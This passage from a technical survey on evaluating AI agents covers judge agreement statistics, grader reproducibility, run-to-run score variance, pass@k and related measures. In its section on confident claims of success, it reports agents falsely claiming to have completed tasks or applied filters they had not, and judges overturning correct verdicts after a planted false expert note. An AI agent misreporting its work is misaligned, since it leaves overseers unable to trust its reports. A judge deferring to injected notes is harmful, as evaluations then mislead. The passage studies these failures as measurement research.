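The judge is equally good in both sets, but kappa is lower in the lopsided one because chance agreement is much higher there. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low kappa still matters, because in the lopsided set the judge fails 116 runs, only 18 of which are actually incorrect, and a grader that passed every run would agree with people 98% of the time.

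Some researchers replace kappa with other coefficients. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two of them, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is just raw agreement rescaled (twice the agreement, minus 1). AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning that it is not a drop-in replacement for kappa. In the lopsided set, AC1 is 0.89 for the invented judge but 0.98 for a grader that passes everything, so a high AC1 doesn't show that a judge can spot failures.

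It is better to publish all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) along with sensitivity and specificity, both of which are 90% in each set. Researchers should also label extra runs from the rarer class, because with only 20 incorrect runs, the 95% Wilson interval for specificity is 70% to 97%.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is sometimes more informative than the raw agreement rate. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a rule-based measure each assessed whether the record supported the agent's answer in 1,917 runs. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but kappa was 0.09. The judge counted 6.4% of answers as supported and the rule counted 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

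### Stable verdicts and irrelevant changes

A language model judge can give almost the same verdicts every time it is run and still be influenced by something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two chat answers. On one set of questions, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as consistent (98.6%), but swapping the order changed only 2.2% of its verdicts.

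An average can also hide a few very unstable items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models never changed their verdict on many questions, but one of them had a flip rate of 56% on a reasoning question.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides ready-made tests that alter the layout, wording or length of a response without changing its quality, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. It also reverses the meaning of responses, which should change the verdict. Without these reversals, a judge that passed every response would look perfectly robust.

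The judge's instructions can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples given to a model judging answers about videos. When most examples showed accepted answers, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by up to 26.8 points. An equal skew towards rejections had no comparable effect.

### Confident claims of success

An agent may report that it completed a task when it failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and found it in 616 of 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs (36%). To test whether language models can detect it, Advani had five models judge about 300 runs under several sets of instructions, then converted each verdict and its stated confidence into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

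Advani summarises these scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

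The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had. Among failed runs, three of the judges gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent's closing language was confident than when the agent admitted failure. Lù and colleagues describe a similar error, in which an agent claimed to have applied a search filter it had not applied, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning.

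τ²-bench's grader may have wrongly rejected some of the 616 runs, as it did the $708 answer, but this can't explain such low scores. Even if a fifth of these runs were really successes, a perfect judge would score 0.90, assuming the recorded successes were right.

Advani's result for AppWorld, a best AUROC of 0.54, is much weaker evidence. It compares false successes with runs in which the agent reported its own failure. Since both groups failed, a judge that correctly and confidently failed every run would score 0.5.

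Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in labelled τ²-bench runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. Reviewing the 10% of runs it flagged as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, the classifier recognises typical language without checking the outcome, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse.

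Advani's judges were models from 2024 and 2025 that could only read the record. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, that could also run code and query the database. Each judge graded each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges then repeated the grading with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved but still marked the run as a failure.

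In most of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. When warned to distrust earlier reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but the note also led it to correct fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. The simplest precaution is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's input.

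### Votes, narrower questions and human labels

Taking a majority vote helps with random errors. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of grading a run correctly each time, the majority of three verdicts is correct 89.6% of the time. If a confident closing message misleads it every time, extra votes do nothing. Using different models helps less than people might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges:

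effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges of chat answers, ρ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about five independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a ρ of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. This equivalent number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides and does not predict its accuracy. Those three models had the most accurate majority vote of any panel tested on the same data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

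Narrower questions make judging easier. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that marked individual rubric criteria for phone agents agreed with people 95.7% of the time (kappa 0.89). The question also has to be clear. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a model compared pairs of evaluation designs. It matched the experts' majority in 97.5% of cases when judging which design had more relevant metrics, but in only 50% when judging which had the better plan.

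Rubrics introduce their own errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models add requirements that are not in the task and penalise one mistake under several criteria. They therefore have the model write the rubric before it sees the run, so that it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.

If some bias remains, a human-labelled subset can correct the average score. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

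estimated success rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled runs

Suppose a judge passes 62% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. On another 100 runs, chosen at random, the judge passes 60 and people pass 52. The judge's pass rate is 8 points higher than people's, so we subtract 8 points from 62% to get an estimate of 54%. The uncertainty also depends on how often the verdicts differ on individual runs. If 12 of the 100 runs passed only with the judge and 4 only with people, the 95% margin is about ±8 points, compared with ±10 from the human labels alone. The 1,000 judge verdicts reduce the uncertainty only about as much as 40 extra human labels would.

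PPI++, the method that Fiedler tested, refines this formula by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − its pass rate on labelled runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. In the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to about ±7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, with large samples, even the original formula is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

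The labelled runs must be a random sample. Labelling only disputed runs or recorded failures would bias the correction. Very small samples are also a problem, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items for its software. Any errors in the human labels also carry over into the correction. The correction adjusts only the average. Each run keeps its original reward, so a model trained on those rewards still learns from the judge's mistakes.

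## Does the same piece of work always get the same reward?

Grading the same saved work more than once separates the grader's inconsistency from the agent's. The saved work is a patch for a programming task, or the final database and the conversation for a customer-service task. The reward can still change because of the grader itself or the machine and software it runs on.

### The re-grading test

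The tester grades each saved item *n* times and counts the items that received more than one reward:

unstable share = items with at least two different rewards / items graded

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests on 1,929 saved patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses test results to choose between its versions. The researchers tested each patch three times with four processors, then three times with a quarter of one. With four processors, only 2 patches (0.1%) received different verdicts across the three runs, both for the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. With a quarter of a processor, the majority verdict changed on those two patches and no others. All 11,574 runs took about 69 hours of container time, so this check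 takes little compute compared with running agents.

A result of zero changes is weaker evidence than it looks. If a grader passes an item with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that all *n* verdicts agree is

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a patch passes nine times in ten, three runs give the same verdict 73% of the time, so a test with three runs usually misses the inconsistency. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 29 runs, or 299 for a patch that fails one time in a hundred. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 executions and still does not guarantee that it found every rare case.

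The number of items matters separately from how many times each is graded. If none of *m* independent items changes, the 95% upper bound on the share that would change under the same test is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). For example, Ding and colleagues graded 59 accepted patches from SWE-bench Pro with the network switched off, and every patch still passed. The 95% upper bound on the true rejection rate is still 4.95%. They would have needed 99 patches to bring it below 3%, and grading the same 59 more often would not have lowered it.

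Repeating a test also won't expose a wrong verdict if the cause stays the same in every run. Seven of the archived patches, all for one task from the web framework Django, passed all 42 runs on the first machine. When a member of the team repeated the experiment on a second machine, the same patches failed all 42 runs with database errors. On either machine alone, the verdicts would have looked perfectly stable. The team did not establish the cause or which verdict was right. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading the repeats over different machines, days, random seeds and test orders.

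Even a stable verdict can be wrong. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a grader the researchers built for SWE-bench tasks consistently failed 23 of 50 patches known to be correct. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) reports that no verdict changed in 100 gradings of 20 saved items, but on one of the ten tasks, the developers' repair and the unrepaired code received the same verdict. Testers should therefore combine repeated grading with tests on items whose correct verdict is already known.

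### Why verdicts change

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Tests are often flaky because they depend on order. A test may pass only if another test has run first, or only if Python lists the members of a set in a particular order. Random seeds and time zones can also make tests flaky.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, screened for such tests by running each task's reference patch three times with different seeds and shuffled test orders. It discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, another collection of programming tasks. These rates are much higher than the one unstable task in 200 that Ding and colleagues found, perhaps because shuffling exposes more problems and because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified. They probably understate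 the problem, since three runs miss many rare failures. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) also requires three identical results, each from a separate container.

Other tests depend on the machine's speed. Several of the verdicts that differed on Ding and colleagues' second machine involved Django tests that check when stored data expires. A test that is flaky in one environment may also look stable in another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-ran 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky. Only 49 changed their verdict in 100 plain repeats, and including runs under artificial stress raised the total to 62.

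Network connections are another cause. Nine archived patches for two Sphinx tasks failed every time in Ding and colleagues' experiment because the tests fetch a web page and the containers had no network access. Online software packages can also change after a benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 43% of the repaired tasks had problems of this kind. Cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks were affected (kappa 0.21 to 0.41), so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions.

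Benchmark developers can remove the dependence on the network by storing copies of packages and web responses. But if they store only what the reference solution needs, the grader may reject a correct solution that uses something else. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a package store of this kind for 11 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reference patch passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed every run. All six passed once the researchers added the missing packages. The researchers had chosen tasks where this might happen, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

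If the grader is a language model, it can give the same work different verdicts because it generates each word partly at random. How often this happens varies with the model and the prompt. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), three models classified the same pieces of test code three times, and the share of answers that differed between two repetitions ranged from 0% to 25%. Judging an agent's run is harder than that task, so the range may not apply to it.

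People often rerun flaky tests after a failure. This helps correct work but also gives incorrect work more chances to pass. If a faulty patch passes 10% of the time, allowing up to three runs raises its chance of a reward to 27%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every retry as a new grading of the same work, so readers can see how many attempts a pass required. A majority vote over a fixed number of gradings is fairer than stopping at the first pass, because it treats passes and failures alike.

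### Rewards based on speed

Some benchmarks reward an agent for making software faster. Measured running times almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every item would count as unstable under the pass-or-fail formula. A better measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean:

CV = *s* / *x̄*

For example, if five runs of the same program take 9.6, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 seconds, the mean is 10 seconds, the standard deviation is 0.32 seconds and the CV is 3.2%.

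*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerfRace, a benchmark of 100 real software projects. An agent tries to speed up a fixed job, such as compiling a database program, and its reward is the original measurement divided by the new one, or 0 if the output is wrong. The team ran each unmodified project repeatedly and required the measurements to have a coefficient of variation (CV) below 10%. Of the 99 tasks that measure elapsed time, 84 had a CV below 6%, including 20 below 2%, and the other 15 were between 6% and 9%. The remaining task measures "gas", the computing cost that the Ethereum network assigns to a transaction, and the result was 874,508 in each of three fresh containers.

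These figures show that careful developers can build a large set of fairly steady timed tasks. The set included only tasks with a CV below 10%, so we can't use the figures to estimate how steady timed tasks are in general.

The way a benchmark combines scores can magnify the remaining noise. PerfRace lets an agent submit repeatedly and keeps the best correct result, so an agent that submits more often gets more chances at a lucky measurement. If random error gives each score a standard deviation of 3%, ten submissions of unchanged code would produce a best score of about 1.05 on average, an apparent speed-up of 5%.

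Timings can also differ between batches of runs even when the CV within each batch is low. In one PerfRace run, an agent changed a compiler and measured a 9.4% improvement, but it had timed the old and new versions in separate batches. When it alternated between the two versions, their median times were nearly identical. Alternating spreads gradual changes in the machine over both versions.

### Old runs under new graders

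When benchmark developers correct a grader, they can apply the new version to saved runs instead of paying to run every agent again. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu used it to regrade public run files with four versions of the grading software, varying the software and the task data separately to see which caused each change in reward.

| Tasks | What changed | What users were told | Effect on saved runs |
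|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | list of fixes, no warning about comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts flipped |
| Banking | corrections to the grading code | scores not comparable with earlier ones | 4 of 136 pairs of entries changed order |
| Telecom | the command misread the type of run | no error message | four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

Release 1.0.0 introduced the airline changes but left the database and the airline's policy as they were. Liu re-graded four older files of 200 runs each. Nearly one in ten verdicts flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so the flips partly cancelled out in the averages. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, enough to reverse the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores from a re-graded file therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from a file that still has its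 original rewards.

Sierra handled the banking change in release 1.0.1 much better. It warned users and published the leaderboard from before and after the change. In the files that Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure, and all the changes came from the grading code. But some models gained more than others, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. The new order may well be more accurate, but it came from regrading the same work.

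The telecom result was an error. In these tasks, the customer's phone has its own tools, for example to change its settings. A "solo" run has no simulated customer, so the agent uses the phone's tools. The re-grading command identifies solo runs by a specific agent name, but four files used a closely related name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the phone's tools. Every saved action on the phone then returned a "not found" message. The command issued a warning for each one but continued and printed a score. One score fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the error.

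Ding and colleagues ran into a more obvious version of this problem. Version 5.0.2 of SWE-bench's grader returned "not found" for all 6,006 archived test logs because the logs lacked two lines that mark where the test output starts and ends. After the researchers added those lines, the new grader agreed with the old one on every verdict. People investigate when every result is missing, but they may report a plausible score of 17% without checking it.

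### The grader's actions in the agent's record

Re-grading is also unreliable if the saved record contains actions the agent never took. This happens in HAL's airline archive because the original τ-bench records the agent's and the grader's actions in a single list, and HAL's software saves the whole list as the agent's. The grader's actions are the copies of the reference solution that Liu used to identify graded runs. Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the models' own output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

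This breaks re-grading because the program rebuilds the final state by repeating the saved actions on the original database. If the list includes the reference solution, an agent that did nothing can appear to have completed the task, and an agent that booked the right flight can appear to have booked it twice. Liu tested this on records whose reference solution has at least two actions besides ending the conversation. Repeating the saved lists unchanged reproduced the original reward in 70% of these records, and removing the grader's actions first raised that to 92%. The grader's actions also contaminate the data for researchers who use the records to count an agent's actions or train a new model.

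Cutting off the end of each list does not always remove the reference actions. When HAL's general-purpose scaffold transfers a customer to a human representative, the grader runs immediately and the scaffold then adds a closing message, which leaves the reference actions in the middle of the list. Even the cleaned lists are an imperfect substitute for the final state. Repeating only the agent's own actions reproduced the reward for 97% of graded runs with the airline-specific scaffold and 84% of those with the general-purpose one. Saving the final database as well would let a new grader inspect it without having to rebuild it.

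### Keeping rewards comparable

Benchmark developers can prevent most of these problems by pinning the grader, which means fixing its exact version and recording that version with every reward. They also need to record which saved work, task data and software environment were used, since a change in any of them can change the verdict. When Ding and colleagues regraded the same patches with rebuilt versions of the same containers, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed.

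The grader should work in a separate copy of the environment and keep its own log. Liu also recommends labelling each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the grader in separate containers. When the agent finishes, the software saves the agent's files and copies them into the grading container, so the maintainers can grade the same files again after a correction.

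After every change to the grader, the maintainers should re-grade the saved work and publish the old and new reward for each task, with the reason for any difference. They should count changes from pass to fail separately from changes from fail to pass, because the two can cancel out in an average. The software should also stop if too many replayed actions return something different from the original run. A contributor has proposed an optional limit of this kind for τ²-bench. The limit would have exposed the telecom error, but Sierra had not adopted it by early November 2026.

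Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses its version numbers to show how much work an update requires. A change in the first number means agents must attempt the tasks again, a change in the second means saved work must be re-graded, and a change in the third means old results still count. Pinning a software package to a particular version falls in the third group, which may be too optimistic. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, eight patches for the astronomy library Astropy failed every run in the old containers and passed every run in the rebuilt ones, which had a different version of the program that runs the tests. The researchers did not confirm that this program was the cause. Re-grading a sample of saved work before reusing old scores would reveal such a change.

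## How much does the score change when the agent is run again?

An agent that attempts the same task again may take a different route to a different result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this changes scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, tried each pair at two temperatures and ran every set-up ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At 0, it should always pick the most likely one.)

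Within each of the 12 set-ups, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The widest gap was for Mistral's Devstral 2, which scored between 60.6% and 66.6% with identical settings. The gap between best and worst tends to widen as testers add runs, so the standard deviation is easier to compare between studies. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across the set-ups, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two single runs of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A developer who ran the agent once before and once after a change that had no effect would see a gain of 2 points or more about one time in six.

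An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary much more. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times, and its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one never passed and 16 changed from run to run, with gains on some cases offsetting losses on others. Partial credit can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

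Strong agents' scores on familiar benchmarks can vary less between runs. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% ± 1.8 points over five runs of 50 desktop tasks, a margin smaller than the 2 points each task contributes.

### Where the variation comes from

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* traces the variation to sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. Sampling is the most obvious source, but runs can still differ when the temperature is set to 0. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference in the total can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists these effects among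 the reasons repeated runs differ at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores in any set-up. With one scaffold, it also lowered the coding model DeepSWE-Preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. The model's runs typically diverged at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word) at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

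Such small differences can decide whether the agent solves the task. In one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

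In customer-service benchmarks, the simulated customer adds randomness, for example by revealing the booking number late or settling for less than the script specifies. The consistency scores that Rabanser and colleagues report for τ-bench do not separate the customer's effect from the agent's.

The computer also affects the score, because coding agents install packages and run programs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's servers treated those recommendations as hard limits and stopped any container that exceeded them, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from strict limits to no limits.

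| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| as recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| three times the recommendation | 2.1% | no clear difference |
| none | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Larger increases let agents succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, probably because those tasks need fewer resources.

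Time limits can have a similar effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for four scientific tasks. They also varied the model, the information in the instructions and two other settings. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. That share would have been smaller if the researchers had chosen configurations that differed more.

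More runs on the same computer will average out the effect of sampling, but not the effect of resource limits. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which the software stops the task. It also suggests running the benchmark on several days, because pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this. Anthropic would be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points until testers have matched their set-ups.

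### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarise what repeated attempts can achieve. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

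Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The pass^k formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The pass@k formula subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. A benchmark's result is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, 21 contain only successes, so pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power gives 16.8%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average because it treats the observed success rate as exact. Pass@5 is 100% because only three runs failed, so any five must include a success.

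A more serious mistake is to raise the *average* success rate of a whole benchmark to the power *k*. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average is 0.75, and 0.75⁵ is 0.24. The correct value is

pass^5 = ½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ = 0.52

The agent keeps passing the easy tasks however many times they are repeated, so consistency falls much more slowly than the average success rate suggests, unless every task has the same success rate.

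Real results show the same pattern. The middle column gives the mistaken calculation for two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@1 to the fifth power | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 76.2% |

The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is 37.4 points for the first agent and 27.1 for the second. The largest gap the paper reports, 24.9 points, is smaller because it covers only the range from pass@1 to pass@5.

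An agent may repeat a smaller share of its successes when the tasks are harder. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 in all three runs. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one in all three runs.

### Variation between tasks and within them

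Two things make the results of a set of runs vary. Some tasks are harder than others, and the agent can succeed and fail on the same task. Let *pᵢ* be the true chance of success on task *i*, and μ the average over all tasks. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result then splits exactly in two:

μ(1 − μ) = B + W

B, the variance between tasks, is the variance of the *pᵢ*. W, the variance within tasks, is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). W is 0 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0.25 if each task has a 50% chance of success. In the example with an average of 0.75, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.125, which add up to 0.1875.

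The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

In the example, the ICC is 0.33. The ICC is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same tasks, so a high value means that one run predicts fairly well which tasks the agent will solve in the next.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty. W can also be calculated from their published figures.

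| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Variance within tasks (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

At Level 3, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent. Its results on a given question varied more than twice as much as those of GPT-4o, which nearly always failed (last column). Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the ICC that GPT-5 was more consistent, but its ICC is higher because it solved some questions regularly and others rarely, which increased the variance between questions even more than the variance within them.

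The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77.3% against 63.5%) but had a lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). This was partly because GPT-5's scores varied more within questions (W was 0.089 against 0.063), but mostly because the variance between questions (B) was half as large, as happens when an agent does well on most questions. Reports should therefore always give B and W with an ICC.

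Estimates of the ICC also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. With *k* runs per task, luck adds W/*k* to the apparent variance between tasks, which inflates the estimate most when *k* is small. Mustahsan and colleagues do not subtract this amount, and doing so would probably remove most of the decline. Their advice to use 8 to 16 runs for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones may therefore call for more runs than necessary.

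An agent's ICC describes how well its runs separate easy tasks from hard ones. It doesn't show whether we can tell that agent apart from another. Two agents that each have an ICC of 0.7 could have the same success rate or differ by 30 percentage points.

### More tasks or more runs?

To judge a difference between agents, a tester needs the standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be from its true value. If the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest, then for *N* tasks with *k* runs each,

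standard error = √(B/*N* + W/(*Nk*))

In practice, the tester can average the runs for each task, calculate the standard deviation of those averages and divide it by √*N*.

Repeated runs of one task share its difficulty, so they contain less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. A common mistake is to treat all *Nk* runs as independent and compute the standard error as √(μ(1 − μ)/(*Nk*)). For 100 tasks with ten runs each, and the same B and W as in the example, that gives 1.4 points instead of the correct 2.7. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four statistical methods and reports that those that ignore the grouping of runs by task give biased estimates of performance.

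With a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks gives the most precise average. A budget of 400 runs could buy any of these in the example:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.2 points |

This assumes that another task costs no more than another run. A good task can take an expert days to write and check, so repeating existing tasks is often cheaper. The most efficient number of runs per task is

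*k* = √((W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

In the example, W is twice B. If a new task costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task is √(2 × 50) = 10.

More runs are also the right choice if the question is about consistency, which one run per task cannot measure, or about these particular tasks. In the second case, B drops out and the standard error is √(W/(*Nk*)). Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed from this kind of variation. To detect a true difference Δ between two agents 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

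runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the whole benchmark's score from run to run. With their median of 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of the benchmark per agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. These numbers would be higher for a smaller benchmark. They also apply only to the 500 tasks that the agents attempted, so a clear winner there could still lose on new ones.

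When a benchmark has only one task, the variation between runs can't be averaged out across tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical variation between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six average scores. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and distinguishing the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

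### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester should subtract their results task by task. This removes the difficulty that the tasks have in common. Suppose two invented agents attempt 100 tasks five times each:

| Number of tasks | Successes by A in 5 runs | Successes by B in 5 runs | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
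| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |

A scores 69.2% and B scores 64.4%, so A leads by 4.8 points. The 100 per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.178, which makes the standard error 0.178/√100, or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1.3 to 8.3 points, so A is probably better on tasks like these. If the tester ignored the pairing and combined the two agents' separate standard errors, the interval would run from −6.2 to 15.8 points, and the comparison would look inconclusive.

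A single run of each agent would not have been enough. With these success rates, it would typically show about 11 tasks that only A solved and 6 that only B solved. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such data, which uses only the tasks on which the agents differ:

(|11 − 6| − 1)² / (11 + 6) = 0.94

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level.

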